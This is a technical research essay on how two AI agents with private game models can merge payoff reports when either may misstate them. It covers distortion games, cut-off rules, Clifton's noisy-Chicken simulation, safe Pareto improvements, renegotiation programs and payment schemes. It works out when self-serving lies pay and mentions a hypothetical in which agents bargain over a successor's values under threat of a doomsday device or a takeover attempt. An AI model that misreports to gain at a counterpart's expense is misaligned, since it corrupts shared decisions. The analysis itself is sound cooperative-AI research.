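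Restricting what agents can report doesn't necessarily stop them from lying. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) considers groups dividing objects when members can report only whether they want each one. Maximising the product of the payoffs gives nobody a reason to lie, but the Nash rule with a disagreement point still gives some members one. Economists have studied lying about fallbacks less than lying about preferences. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, assumes that everyone can observe what each agent owns and will keep if talks fail, and leaves the case where they can't for future work. That case seems more realistic for AI agents with private default policies.

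### When both agents lie about their preferences

In a *distortion game*, players choose what preferences to report, and a bargaining rule turns the reports into an outcome. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied the simplest case. Two agents divide one good under the Nash rule, everyone knows that both want more of it, and they may report only risk-averse or risk-neutral preferences. Claiming to be risk neutral is then a dominant strategy for each agent, and when both do so, they split the good equally.

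Part of the reason is a guarantee the Nash rule gives each agent. We rescale each agent's reported payoffs so that getting nothing is worth 0 and getting the whole good is worth 1. The rule then picks an agreement worth *v* to agent 1 and *w* to agent 2.

1. No agreement has a larger product than *vw*. Because the reports rule out a taste for risk, the possible payoffs form a convex set, so they all lie on or below the line that touches the curve of constant product at (*v*, *w*).
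2. That line meets agent 1's axis at 2*v*.
3. Giving agent 1 everything is possible and is worth 1 to it, so 2*v* is at least 1 and *v* is at least 1/2. The same argument applies to *w*.

Each agent therefore gets at least half of its reported maximum payoff. For an agent that claims to be risk neutral, that guarantees at least half of the good. If both agents claim to be risk neutral, each gets exactly half.

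The equal split in the example above is less fair than it looks, because agent 2's lie raises its share from a third to a half, while agent 1 really is risk neutral and has nothing to misstate. Gómez (2003) objects in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, a University of Copenhagen discussion paper, that this outcome favours whichever agent is more risk averse. He also sees no reason why an agent willing to lie would limit itself to risk-averse lies when no arbitrator forces it to.

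He therefore lets agents claim to like risk. If the reported payoffs no longer form a convex set, a coin toss decides who gets the whole good. Any division that both agents truly like at least as much as the coin toss can then be an equilibrium. In the example, agent 2 can end up with any share between 1/4 and 1/2. An agent can also gain by committing first. If agent 1 commits first to the claim that three quarters of the good is worth only half as much to it as the whole, it will get at least three quarters under any deal. Agent 2 can then choose only between a quarter of the good and a coin toss that it values no more. In other equilibria, both agents make such greedy claims that the coin toss takes place. The toss is worth 0.5 to each, while honest reports would have given them 0.67 and 0.58.

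Results for several goods are more encouraging. Two agents each own half a unit of processor time and half a unit of storage. Agent 1 mostly needs processor time and agent 2 mostly needs storage. Agent 1's true payoff is *a*^(3/4)*b*^(1/4) and agent 2's is *a*^(1/4)*b*^(3/4), where *a* is the agent's processor time and *b* its storage. Suppose both falsely claim that a unit of processor time is worth the same to them as a unit of storage. Given its report, agent 2 will refuse any deal that gives it less than one unit in total, so agent 1 can get at most one of the two units available. The best such bundle for agent 1 is three quarters processor time and one quarter storage. Agent 2 wants exactly the rest, so neither can gain by changing its report, and each agent's payoff rises from 0.5 without a deal to 0.57.

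The false reports work like a price list from which each agent, starting with the same budget, buys what it likes best. Economists call the result a constrained equal-income competitive allocation, where "constrained" means that no agent can plan to buy more than exists. It is efficient, and neither agent envies the other, because each could have afforded the other's bundle. Sobel (1981) proved in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* that, for two agents and any number of goods, every such allocation is an equilibrium outcome of the distortion game. The theorem covers the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules and requires the agents to report concave payoffs that increase with the amounts they receive. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel later extended the result to a rule that puts the agents' payoffs on a common scale and then maximises their total.

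Kıbrıs's 2002 paper allows unequal starting shares and any bargaining rule that is efficient by the reported payoffs and leaves nobody worse off than without a deal. He also proves a partial converse: for two agents trading private goods, every equilibrium in which both report linear payoffs leads to a competitive allocation. With more agents, he also needs to assume that each prefers having some of every good to having none of one. *Let them cheat!* (Velez and Thomson, 2012) examines a different rule, which equalises how much each agent sacrifices, measured by the size of the set of bundles it would have preferred. Lying again leads to the equal-income allocations if agents want more of every good as they get richer. The paper also shows that, without that condition, the outcomes of lying may not match those allocations.

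These theorems offer limited comfort to two agents reporting game models:

- Equilibria in which agents make other kinds of report can exist, and the converse results do not cover them. Gómez points out that Sobel himself gave an example.
- The agents have to report the right prices. In the example they could agree on equal prices by symmetry, but agents with private and lopsided needs have no obvious way to find them.
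- The results can fail for public goods, which both agents use at once. Kıbrıs gives a case in which each agent reports so low a value that they produce none of the good, although both would gain from it.

The agents lie even in the favourable cases, so designers who want honest reports for other purposes gain nothing. *The Walrasian rule is OM* cites James Schummer's proof that, for two agents with linear preferences, the only efficient rules that make honest reporting a dominant strategy are dictatorships.

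Lying can also leave both sides worse off when the solution rule is to play an equilibrium of the reported game. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study people who each tell a learning agent what they want and then let the agents play repeatedly. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus total output, and each firm's true cost per unit is 1/2.

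| Reported costs | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest, 1/2 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| Firm 1 claims 3/8, firm 2 is honest | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Both claim 2/5, the equilibrium | 1/50 | 1/50 |

A firm that understates its cost makes its own agent produce more, and the other agent responds by producing less. When both firms do this, their agents overproduce, and each firm earns 28 per cent less than if both had been honest. Kolumbus and Nisan also construct a game in which both sides gain from the lies. Mutual lying can therefore help or harm both sides, and designers have to work out its effect for each game and solution rule.

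### What a small error can do to an equilibrium

An honest agent's strategy in the merged game may be a poor choice in the game it believes it is in, but there is a limit to how much it could gain by switching. If every payoff in the merged game is within *e* of the corresponding payoff in the agent's own model, then any equilibrium of the merged game is a 2*e*-equilibrium in that model, meaning that no player can gain more than 2*e* by changing its own strategy alone.

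To prove this, let *s* be the equilibrium, and let *s*′ be the same combination after any single player switches to another strategy. Let *m* be that player's payoff in the merged game and *u* its payoff in the agent's own model.

1. The switch can't pay in the merged game, so *m*(*s*′) ≤ *m*(*s*).
2. Each payoff differs by at most *e* between the two games, so *u*(*s*′) ≤ *m*(*s*′) + *e* and *m*(*s*) ≤ *u*(*s*) + *e*.
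3. Putting these together, *u*(*s*′) ≤ *m*(*s*′) + *e* ≤ *m*(*s*) + *e* ≤ *u*(*s*) + 2*e*.

The proof also covers players who randomise, because an average of payoffs that are each off by at most *e* is itself off by at most *e*. The bound can't be tightened in general. Suppose two actions have equal payoffs in the merged game, but the first is really worth *e* less and the second *e* more. A player that takes the first could then gain 2*e* by switching.

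When two agents average their payoff tables, each entry in the merged game is halfway between their reports. If no entry differs by more than 0.3, the merged game is within 0.15 of an honest agent's own model, so by that model the agent could gain at most 0.3 by abandoning its part of the merged game's solution. This holds whether the other agent lied, made a mistake or was right.

The guarantee doesn't specify which equilibrium the agents play. Suppose both agents correctly believe that agent 2 gets 3.1 when it insists and agent 1 yields, and that the rest of the Chicken table is unchanged.

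| Outcome | True payoffs | True total | Total after agent 1's lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 insists, agent 2 yields | 3, 1 | 4.0 | 4.15 |
| Agent 1 yields, agent 2 insists | 1, 3.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

If both agents report honestly, agent 2 insists in the welfare-optimal equilibrium. If agent 1 instead reports that insisting alone is worth 3.3 to it, it overstates the value by 0.3. Averaging the two agents' reports halves the overstatement to 0.15, but that is still enough to give the equilibrium where agent 1 insists the higher total payoff. Agent 1's actual payoff rises from 1 to 3, while agent 2's falls from 3.1 to 1.

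The bound still holds because agent 2 would get −10 if both agents insisted. It has no reason to deviate alone, but it has still lost 2.1. Any overstatement above 0.2 would have done the same. A merging rule can therefore keep the game very close to an honest agent's model and still not protect that agent from a large loss if the solution rule can jump from one equilibrium to another.

### Smoothing the choice

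Treating close totals as a tie and tossing a public coin replaces the single jump in payoffs with two jumps half as large, so a tiny lie can still help an agent. Suppose the agents toss a coin whenever the totals are within 0.5 of each other. The lie above then gains nothing. But when agent 2's outcome leads by just over 0.5, a tiny lie by agent 1 triggers the coin toss and raises agent 1's average payoff from 1 to about 2. When agent 1's outcome leads by just under 0.5, a tiny lie by agent 1 makes its outcome certain and raises its payoff from about 2 to 3.

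Smooth randomisation removes the jumps. Let *D* be the total in the merged game when agent 1 insists, minus the total when agent 2 insists. The agents could let agent 1 insist with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*D*/*T*)),

where *T* is a number that the designers choose. A larger *T* makes the choice more random. With *T* = 1, honest reports in the example give *D* = −0.1 and agent 1 insists 47.5 per cent of the time. The lie changes *D* to 0.05 and the probability to 51.25 per cent, so agent 1 gains 0.075 on average instead of 2. More generally, the probability never rises faster than 1/(4*T*) per unit of *D*. Since averaging halves the lie and agent 1 gains 2 from winning, an overstatement of *k* gains at most *k*/(4*T*).

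The drawback is that the agents sometimes choose the worse outcome. If the true totals differ by 2 and *T* is 1, they choose it 12 per cent of the time and lose 0.24 on average. Whatever the difference, the average loss is at most about 0.28*T*. Doubling *T* therefore doubles this maximum, but it also halves the limit on what an agent can gain from a small lie. Designers who expect small distortions and large differences between outcomes should keep *T* low. They also need a source of random numbers that neither agent controls.

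The Nash rule smooths the choice by itself if the agents can agree on lotteries. In the same example, with disagreement payoffs of −1 each, agent 1 insists with probability 0.476 when both report honestly. The lie raises this probability to 0.511, so agent 1 gains only 0.07. The average total is also close to the best possible, at 4.05 compared with 4.1.

An agent can still benefit from a large lie under both methods. If agent 1 wildly overstates its payoff from insisting alone, the smooth formula lets it insist almost every time. Under the Nash rule, its probability of insisting approaches 0.976, and agent 2's average payoff falls to 1.05, barely more than the 1 it would get by always yielding. Agent 2 still gains 2.05, which is the guaranteed half of its maximum possible gain of 4.1.

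Both agents then have reason to report extreme values. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses players who report numbers from a limited range and want the average to land near their own targets. If no two targets are the same, then in every equilibrium where players don't randomise, all but at most one of them report an end of the range. Suppose the range is 0 to 10 and there are two players. If they want 2 and 4, they report 0 and 8, and the average is 4. If they want 2 and 9, they report 0 and 10, and the average is 5. With two players and equal weights, the result is always the median of three numbers, the two targets and the midpoint of the range. Honest players would get the same result from the median rule with its fixed value set to that midpoint.

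If two agents each want to insist as often as possible, both will report the limit, as in the threat example. With a fixed range, the lottery then no longer depends on what either agent has observed. Smoothing is useful only if something else keeps each agent's report close to its beliefs.

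## Refusing reports that differ too much

Two agents that can only exchange messages can still discourage lies by refusing to merge reports that are too far apart. The largest gap an agent accepts is its *cut-off*. A lower cut-off catches more lies but also rejects more honest reports.

### What cheap talk can convey

*Signaling Games* (2007) defines a cheap-talk game as a signalling game in which the players' preferences don't depend directly on the signals. A message then matters to the players only through the listener's response. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey.

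In their standard example, an adviser knows a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A decision-maker wants to pick that number, but the adviser wants the pick to be 0.1 higher. If the decision-maker believed exact reports, the adviser would add 0.1 to each. The adviser can still credibly say whether the number is below or above 0.3. The decision-maker then picks 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the number is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both picks. It prefers 0.15 if the number is lower and 0.65 if the number is higher, so it has no reason to lie about which range the number is in. No equilibrium conveys more than this, and if the adviser wanted the pick to be at least 0.25 above the number, it could convey nothing.

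Agents in Chicken have less in common than the adviser and the decision-maker. Agent 1 wants to insist regardless of its reading, so a listener would learn nothing from its report alone. But both agents want to avoid a clash, and a cut-off uses that shared interest. Sending a bold report carries no penalty in itself, but it may lead the other agent to refuse.

Clifton cites Gibbons (1988) on arbitration and Morrow (1994) on international cooperation as earlier studies of this kind of strategy. In Gibbons's model, an arbitrator learns about the right settlement from the offers that the parties submit. Morrow's *Modeling the forms of international cooperation* is closer to the present problem, because its actors have to coordinate without being sure which of several games they are playing. They can cooperate even if they never expect to meet again. However, pooling information interferes with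 deciding who gets the better outcome, and an arrangement can solve only one of these problems. Reports in Chicken likewise help to find the outcome with the larger total and also settle who insists.

### Clifton's simulation

Clifton tested a cut-off on his noisy Chicken game. The readings had an error of size σ = 0.5, and an agent could distort only one number, agent 1's payoff when it insists and agent 2 yields. The agents merged their reports only if the two reported values differed by less than 8σ. Each designer could choose from four distortions, up to a limit of σ, which gave 16 combinations. Clifton simulated 1,000 encounters to find the single equilibrium mentioned earlier.

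He chose the 8σ cut-off by trial and error and says that real training would also search for the best cut-off. His choice was very loose. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, two honest reports differ by more than 8σ about once in 65 million encounters. Even if both agents distort by the maximum, the gap exceeds the cut-off only about once in 90,000 encounters. The agents therefore almost certainly never refused in 1,000 encounters, and the lies stayed small because each distortion was limited to σ. That would also explain why the equilibrium was unique, since a designer who needn't fear a refusal does best with the largest distortion allowed.

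Without that limit, a cut-off of 8 noise units gives almost no protection. In the Chicken example, an agent that always overstates its case by 3.5 units would average 2.98 out of a possible 3 against an honest partner. The honest partner would average 1.00.

Clifton concludes that agents who discourage lies in this way must sometimes fail to agree on a common model. His simulation doesn't show how often this happens, because the cut-off was too loose to have an effect.

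### How strict the cut-off has to be

The Chicken example can provide an answer. Let a clash be worth −*L* to each agent, where *L* was 10 in the earlier sections. The rest of the set-up is unchanged. A positive reading favours agent 1 insisting. The agents average their reports but refuse them if they differ by more than *k*√2, which is *k* standard deviations of the gap between two honest reports.

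Suppose agent 2 is honest and agent 1 adds the same small amount *d* to every report. The sum of the two readings determines who insists in the merged game, and the gap between them (agent 1's reading minus agent 2's) determines whether the agents merge at all. The sum and the gap are independent, and both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √2. They therefore have the same density, *f*, and the same probability, *A*, of lying within *k*√2 of 0.

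1. The lie changes who insists if the sum is between −*d* and 0, which has a probability of about *f*(0)*d*. Agent 1 gains 2 each time, but only if the agents merge, so its average gain is 2*A* *f*(0)*d*.
2. The lie causes a refusal if the gap was just below *k*√2, which has a probability of about *f*(*k*√2)*d*. With readings that far apart, each agent's reading usually favours itself, so under the default policies both insist. The probability of this is *A* again. A clash costs agent 1 an average of *L* + 2, because it would have averaged 2 from merging. Its average loss is therefore *A* *f*(*k*√2)(*L* + 2)*d*.
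3. The lie also prevents some refusals, in cases where each agent's reading strongly favours the other. Under the default policies both would usually have yielded for a payoff of 2, which is also what merging brings on average, so nothing changes.

The gain equals the loss when *f*(*k*√2)/*f*(0) = 2/(*L* + 2). The left side is exp(−*k*²/2), so

*k* = √(2 ln(1 + *L*/2)).

Honesty can be the best constant policy at only one cut-off. An agent gains from a small overstatement if the cut-off is looser, and from a small understatement if it is stricter, because a stricter cut-off makes avoiding a refusal worth more than winning. For *L* = 10, the one cut-off is *k* = 1.89, and larger constant lies don't help there either.

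An honest pair averages 2 − (*L* + 2)Φ(*k*)(1 − Φ(*k*)) each, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as before.

| Clash payoff | Cut-off in noise units (*k*√2) | Honest pairs that refuse | Average payoff if both are honest | Average under the default policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.67 | 24% | 1.58 | 1 |
| −10 | 2.68 | 5.8% | 1.66 | −1 |
| −100 | 3.97 | 0.5% | 1.74 | −23.5 |
| −1,000 | 4.99 | 0.04% | 1.79 | −248.5 |

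A worse clash makes the procedure work better, because the agents can then discourage lies with fewer refusals. But the improvement is slow, since the cut-off grows very gradually with *L*. A cut-off of 8 noise units would be right only if *L* were about 18 million.

The agents also lose something at every level of *L*. When a clash is worth −10, discouraging constant lies lowers their payoff from 2 to 1.66, even though neither agent lies. Nearly half of the refusals end in a clash, and nearly as many end with both agents yielding. Clifton lists punishments for falsely detected defections among the known causes of conflict in equilibrium, and these refusals are an example.

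About half of the refusals look unnecessary, since they occur when each report favours the other agent, which hardly suggests self-serving lies. If agents refuse only when the reports differ too much and each favours the agent that made it, the share of honest pairs that refuse falls to 3 per cent. But their average payoff stays about the same, at 1.65, because the refusals they avoid did not lower it on average.

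Agents also need to be bound to the cut-off. If both designers know that honesty is the best constant policy, a large gap between their agents' reports means only that the errors happened to be large, so both agents would rather merge the reports than risk a clash. But if each expects the other to give in, large lies become safe again. Van Damme and Lang raise this objection to rules that waste something on purpose. Designers can answer it only by building agents that refuse to merge even when refusing is plainly wasteful.

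### When the designers misjudge the situation

To choose a cut-off, designers need to know the size of honest errors and the payoff from a clash, both of which are part of the situation the agents are trying to model. The table shows what happens if designers expect errors of size 1 and a clash payoff of −10, set the cut-off at 2.68 on that basis, and are wrong about one of the two.

| What is actually true | Result |
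|---|---|
| Errors are 1.5 times as large | Honest pairs refuse 21% of the time and average 0.89 each |
| Errors are half as large | An agent that always overstates by 1 unit averages 2.73, and its honest partner 1.06 |
| A clash is worth −100 | Honest pairs average −0.89 each |

All three mistakes are easy to make. For instance, agents that translate the same description separately may make larger errors on unfamiliar games than on familiar ones. A designer can measure the errors by simulating many encounters, but the cut-off is right only if the errors are similar in actual use.

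The two designers may also choose different cut-offs. Since either agent can refuse, the stricter cut-off applies. A designer who believes a clash would be relatively mild therefore imposes extra refusals on a counterpart who thinks it would be a disaster.

### Lies fitted to an agent's own reading

The derivation covered only agents that add the same amount to every report. An agent can do better by choosing its report based on what it has observed.

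Suppose *L* is 10, the cut-off is 2.68, and agent 1's reading is just above 0. If agent 1 shifts its report up slightly, its chance of winning rises by 0.40 per unit, which is the density of agent 2's reading at 0. Winning is worth 2, so the gain is 0.80 per unit. The shift also makes agent 2 refuse in a few more cases, when agent 2's reading is near −2.68. In those cases agent 1 gets −10 from a clash instead of 1 from yielding, a loss of 11. The density there is only 0.011, so the loss is 0.12 per unit, much less than the gain, and agent 1 does better by lying.

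A constant lie doesn't pay because it also raises the reports that were already high, and those are the ones most likely to lead to a refusal. An agent that fits its lies to its reading can leave those reports alone or even lower them. The best replies to an honest partner turn out to be very simple:

- If agent 1's own reading favours agent 1, it should report 0.70, however strong the reading is. It then averages 2.25.
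- If its reading favours agent 2, it should report 1.34. It then averages 2.82.

Overall, agent 1 gets 2.54 instead of 1.66, and its honest partner gets 1.17. Agent 1 should claim more when its reading favours the other side, because it would then yield after a refusal and so doesn't risk a clash. Its report then points in the opposite direction from its reading, and merging the reports makes the choice of outcome worse.

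These figures depend on the true totals always being equal, which makes agent 1's reading no help in predicting agent 2's. If the totals varied from one encounter to the next, a high reading would suggest that agent 2's reading was high too, and the best lie would follow the reading more closely. But a moderate exaggeration would still be hard to tell from an honest report.

Agents with readings of 0.1 and 2 want the same thing, and in this example they also face the same distribution of partners and have the same default action. So unless both reports bring the same average payoff, one agent will gain by copying the other's report. A fixed cut-off on the gap doesn't make the payoffs equal, so the cut-off of 2.68 doesn't give even the Bayesian guarantee. It gives a designers' equilibrium in which both agents are honest, but only if the designers can choose only constant distortions.

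Agents that meet often can use a better test, because repetition exposes a steady bias. In the example, the fitted lies average about 1 and honest reports average 0, so after enough encounters an agent could refuse to deal with a partner whose reports consistently favour that partner too much. An agent that knows of this test can still lie by a smaller amount, and the test doesn't help in a single high-stakes encounter.

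### Making the fallback less harmful

Even honest agents sometimes refuse, so designers have good reason to reduce the harm that follows, and safe Pareto improvements are one way to do so. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on these methods describes a version called simulated conflict. The agents bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

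In the Chicken example, suppose such an arrangement raises the clash payoff from −10 to −2. Both agents benefit if nothing else changes. But a milder clash is a weaker deterrent, so the old cut-off no longer makes honesty the best constant policy.

| Clash payoff | Cut-off | Distortion by each agent | Agents refuse | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2.68 | None | 5.8% | 1.66 |
| −2 | 2.68 | None | 5.8% | 1.89 |
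| −2 | 1.67 | None | 24% | 1.58 |
| −2 | 2.68 | 0.65 | 17% | 1.45 |

In the third row, the designers tighten the cut-off until small lies no longer raise an agent's payoff. The extra refusals outweigh the benefit of a milder clash, and the average payoff falls from 1.66 to 1.58. Honesty still isn't quite the best constant policy, because an agent could get 1.61 by always understating its case by almost two units, though this would also help its partner. No constant overstatement does better than honesty.

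In the fourth row, the designers do not change the cut-off but may choose any constant distortion in their own agent's favour. In equilibrium, each chooses about 0.65. The distortions cancel when the agents merge, but they cause more refusals, so both agents are worse off than with the harsher clash.

If a clash is worth 0 or more under the arrangement, no cut-off can discourage small overstatements. An agent then loses at most 2 from a clash, compared with an average deal, and gains 2 when its overstatement changes who insists. The gap is always less likely to be at the cut-off than the sum is to be at 0, so a small overstatement changes who insists more often than it causes a clash.

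These results don't count against making conflict less harmful in general. If the agents had no merging procedure and didn't change their behaviour, a clash payoff of −2 would raise their average from −1 to 1. The problem arises when the agents report honestly because they fear a clash.

### Keeping demands unchanged

The literature on safe Pareto improvements treats this as a form of moral hazard. Agents that expect a milder conflict may ask for more, and a counterpart that foresees this will refuse to take part. The proposed solution, participation independence, requires that an agent's demands not depend on whether its counterpart takes part. The counterpart then doesn't weaken its bargaining position by joining.

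The distortion in Clifton's procedure corresponds to a demand. An agent has participation independence if it distorts its report by the same amount whether or not its counterpart has agreed to the milder fallback. This removes one reason to refuse the fallback, but it doesn't prevent the outcome in the fourth row. Suppose each designer fixes a distortion of 0.65 in advance because it expects the other to accept the milder fallback. Participation independence holds, because the distortion doesn't depend on whether the other actually accepts. Each agent is better off accepting, since it averages 1.45 if both accept and 0.35 if a clash is still worth −10. But each would have averaged 1.66 if neither designer had expected a milder clash.

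A stricter condition, which the Center on Long-Term Risk provisionally calls *foreknowledge independence*, would rule this out. It requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made had it known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part. In the Center's example, an agent demands 60 per cent of a pie whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known beforehand that the counterpart would stay out. This agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. The Center says that some researchers consider the stricter condition important but that the exact argument for it is unclear.

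The Chicken example provides one such argument, at least where a cut-off has to discourage lies. To satisfy the stricter condition, designers would have to train the reporting policy as if a clash were still worth −10 and add the milder fallback afterwards. The average would then be 1.89, as in the second row of the table. But each designer would gain by secretly training its agent on the milder clash, since an agent that overstates by 0.8 units against an honest partner gets 2.05. So each agent would need a way to check how the other was trained.

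### What renegotiating programs guarantee

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask when agents would voluntarily choose a milder fallback. In their model, each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs. The players may have wrong beliefs about each other, so their programs can still lead to conflict.

In their example, two AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting slots. The first slot is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, the second is worth 1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both players get nothing. Suppose each player thinks the other's program will probably give way to one that always demands its player's favourite slot. Both players then submit programs that always make this demand, and they fail to meet.

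A *renegotiation program* adds a second stage:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default program.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. It looks up the improvement that it would propose on that outcome. If the other program proposes the same one, both carry it out.
4. If the proposals differ, both follow their defaults.

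In the scheduling game, both programs could choose the third slot whenever they would otherwise fail to meet. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if both players add the same renegotiation stage to their programs, neither can end up worse off, whatever their defaults were. They also prove that each player considers some program with this stage at least as good as one without it, if the player is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

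The players may still want different improvements, which brings back the bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set may depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, an agreed rule picks one of the shared outcomes, chosen so that no other shared outcome is better for both players. The players don't have to bargain over that rule, since each can get the same results under a different rule by changing its set.

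In Chicken, the worst an agent can get in any efficient outcome is 1, which it gets by yielding completely. Suppose the agents can bind themselves to lotteries, and their defaults would lead to a clash. Agent 1 can safely add to its set every outcome that gives agent 2 exactly 1 and itself between 1 and 3. Agent 2 gains nothing by provoking a clash to reach one of these outcomes, because it could have had 1 by yielding. Agent 2 can likewise add every outcome that gives agent 1 exactly 1 and itself between 1 and 3. The two additions overlap at (1, 1), so the agents can fall back on that instead of getting −10 each.

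The main theorem is that each player weakly prefers to extend its set in this way, and that if all do so, everyone gets at least its lowest efficient payoff. A further result is that this guarantee can't be improved in general, because players can hold beliefs that leave them with no more than this minimum.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Both players know the actions and payoffs of the underlying game.
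- They submit their programs independently, and each program can read the other exactly.
- A program that never renegotiates treats a renegotiating program as it would treat that program's default.
- If a player adds only outcomes of the kind described above, it is certain that the other will respond, if at all, only by adding outcomes of that kind too.

The last assumption is the most doubtful here. The Center on Long-Term Risk says agents may base their demands on coarse information, such as whether the other side renegotiates at all. An agent that refuses to renegotiate might then bargain harder against one that will. The Center also says the algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback even to a counterpart that has become more aggressive, which invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, but the Center hasn't formally confirmed it. In unpublished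 work, the Center also found that the core argument doesn't seem to require the players to commit at the same time.

In Chicken, the result depends heavily on whether the agents keep their demands unchanged. If a clash is replaced with (1, 1) and both agents keep the crude default policies, they average 1.75 each without merging anything, which is more than the 1.66 that honest agents get with a cut-off when a clash is worth −10. But insisting is now never worse than yielding, since it brings 3 instead of 2 if the other agent yields, and both choices bring 1 if the other insists. If both designers respond by making their agents always insist, each agent gets 1.

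### Whether these methods need a shared model

DiGiovanni and colleagues' proof still needs a common game model, because it assumes that both players know the payoffs. The players can disagree about what the other will do, and they need no common prior over each other's programs, but they have to agree on what each outcome is worth to each of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that a similar construction is possible when payoffs are private, and leave it for future work.

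Accepting an improvement requires less agreement than other parts of the method, because an agent only has to know that it prefers the new outcome to conflict. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a half share, and the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They could agree on a fallback in which, if talks fail, each tries to take over without any such device. They could disagree about who would win, as long as each prefers the fallback to the device being triggered. But they need a common description of the outcomes, so that both mean the same thing by the fallback.

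To protect its bargaining position, agent 1 also needs to know how agent 2 values the possible outcomes, so that it can offer only those that give agent 2 no more than yielding would. If agent 1 underestimates how much agent 2 values an outcome, it may offer a fallback that agent 2 prefers to yielding, which gives agent 2 a reason to let the talks fail.

To simulate a conflict, agents must agree on a simulator, which is itself a model of the game. The two agents that were each 90 per cent sure of winning a prize worth 1 would reject a simulator that gave them even chances, just as they would stay out of the merged game. If fighting reduced each agent's payoff by 0.45 instead of 0.3, they would expect only 0.45 from a real fight and accept the simulation, which offers 0.5, even though both think the simulator is wrong. Agents without a shared model can therefore use this fallback only if a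 real conflict would reduce each agent's payoff by more than it expects to lose through the simulator's errors.

Agents also have to verify more than cheap talk allows. To know that a counterpart hasn't raised its demands in response to the milder fallback, an agent must check what the counterpart would have done without that fallback. Programs that read each other's code can do this in principle. The Center is looking into whether surrogate goals could make verification easier, because a counterpart might then only have to verify that the agent's goal has changed and that the agent makes all its own bargaining decisions.

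## Using payments and later outcomes to reward accuracy

In Clifton's procedure, an agent that exaggerates loses nothing unless the other side refuses the merged game. If agents can transfer money, computing time or anything else that both value, their designers can use those transfers to penalize false reports.

In Chicken, a fixed payment removes the reason to lie if the designers know what each agent gets from insisting alone. Suppose that is 3, and the agent that insists pays 1 to the agent that yields. Both end up with 2, so neither cares who insists. But if agent 1 really gets 4 from insisting alone, it keeps 3 after the payment and still prefers to insist. If it really gets only 2, it would rather yield and collect the payment. The agents disagree about payoffs, among other things, so the designers need payments that work without knowing the exact payoffs.

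### Comparing the two reports

*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) considers bidders who have information about each other that the seller lacks. Under conditions the paper specifies, the seller can earn as much on average as if it knew what each bidder was willing to pay. It does this using lotteries whose average value to a bidder depends on that bidder's beliefs about the others.

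The same idea applies to Chicken with two equally likely states. The state determines which outcome has the slightly larger total payoff, the one in which agent 1 insists or the one in which agent 2 does. Each agent gets a reading of the state that is right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. If both agents report the same state, they choose the outcome with the larger total in that state. If their reports differ, they toss a coin.

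Suppose agent 1's reading favours agent 2. If agent 1 claims the opposite, its chance of insisting rises by one half whatever agent 2 reports. Insisting is worth about 2 more than yielding, so agent 1 gains about 1 by lying. If both agents report honestly, their reports match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent, so a false report from agent 1 would clash with an honest one from agent 2 just as often. Suppose an outside body pays each agent 0.28 if the reports match and charges each 1.28 if they don't. An honest agent then roughly breaks even on average, while a liar loses about 1, which cancels the gain from lying.

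If each reading is right with probability *r*, reporting honestly instead of falsely raises the probability of a match by (2*r* − 1)². The bonus and the fine must therefore total at least 1/(2*r* − 1)², which grows quickly as the readings become less accurate.

| Each reading is right | Honest reports match | Bonus for matching | Fine for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 0.28 | 1.28 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
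| 60% | 52% | 12 | 13 |
| 51% | 50.02% | 1,249.5 | 1,250.5 |

In the last row, an honest agent risks a fine of over 1,250 in a game where the two agents share about 4. In the earlier version of noisy Chicken, where the totals are always equal, one agent's reading gives no information about the other's, so no payment of this kind works.

Large fines are a problem for an agent that can't pay them or that dislikes risk. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof by Robert that the seller can no longer extract the full surplus if bidders have limited liability or are risk averse. The designers also need an accurate figure for how often honest reports match. If they expect 52 per cent and the true rate is 50 per cent, the payments in the third row cost each honest agent 0.5 per encounter.

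The two agents can't fund this scheme themselves either, because they earn the bonus at the same time and pay the fine at the same time, so someone else has to hold the money. The payments also create a new equilibrium in which both agents always report that agent 1 should insist. Their reports always match, so both collect the bonus every time. Agent 2 could get a coin toss by reporting the opposite, but the fine would cost it more than the toss is worth.

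Earlier work had shown that the seller can almost always extract everything, but only within a particular family of common priors. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show that the conclusion reverses for broader families in which an agent's beliefs about the others need not reveal its own preferences. The same problem can arise with the two versions of agent 1's payoffs in Chicken, which can't be distinguished by observing its play. If agent 2's readings don't depend on which version is true, both versions of agent 1 expect the same bonuses and fines for any given report, so the payments can't stop one from posing as the other. Comparing reports can discourage lies about facts that both agents have observed, but it doesn't help with values that only one agent knows.

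### When each report adds little

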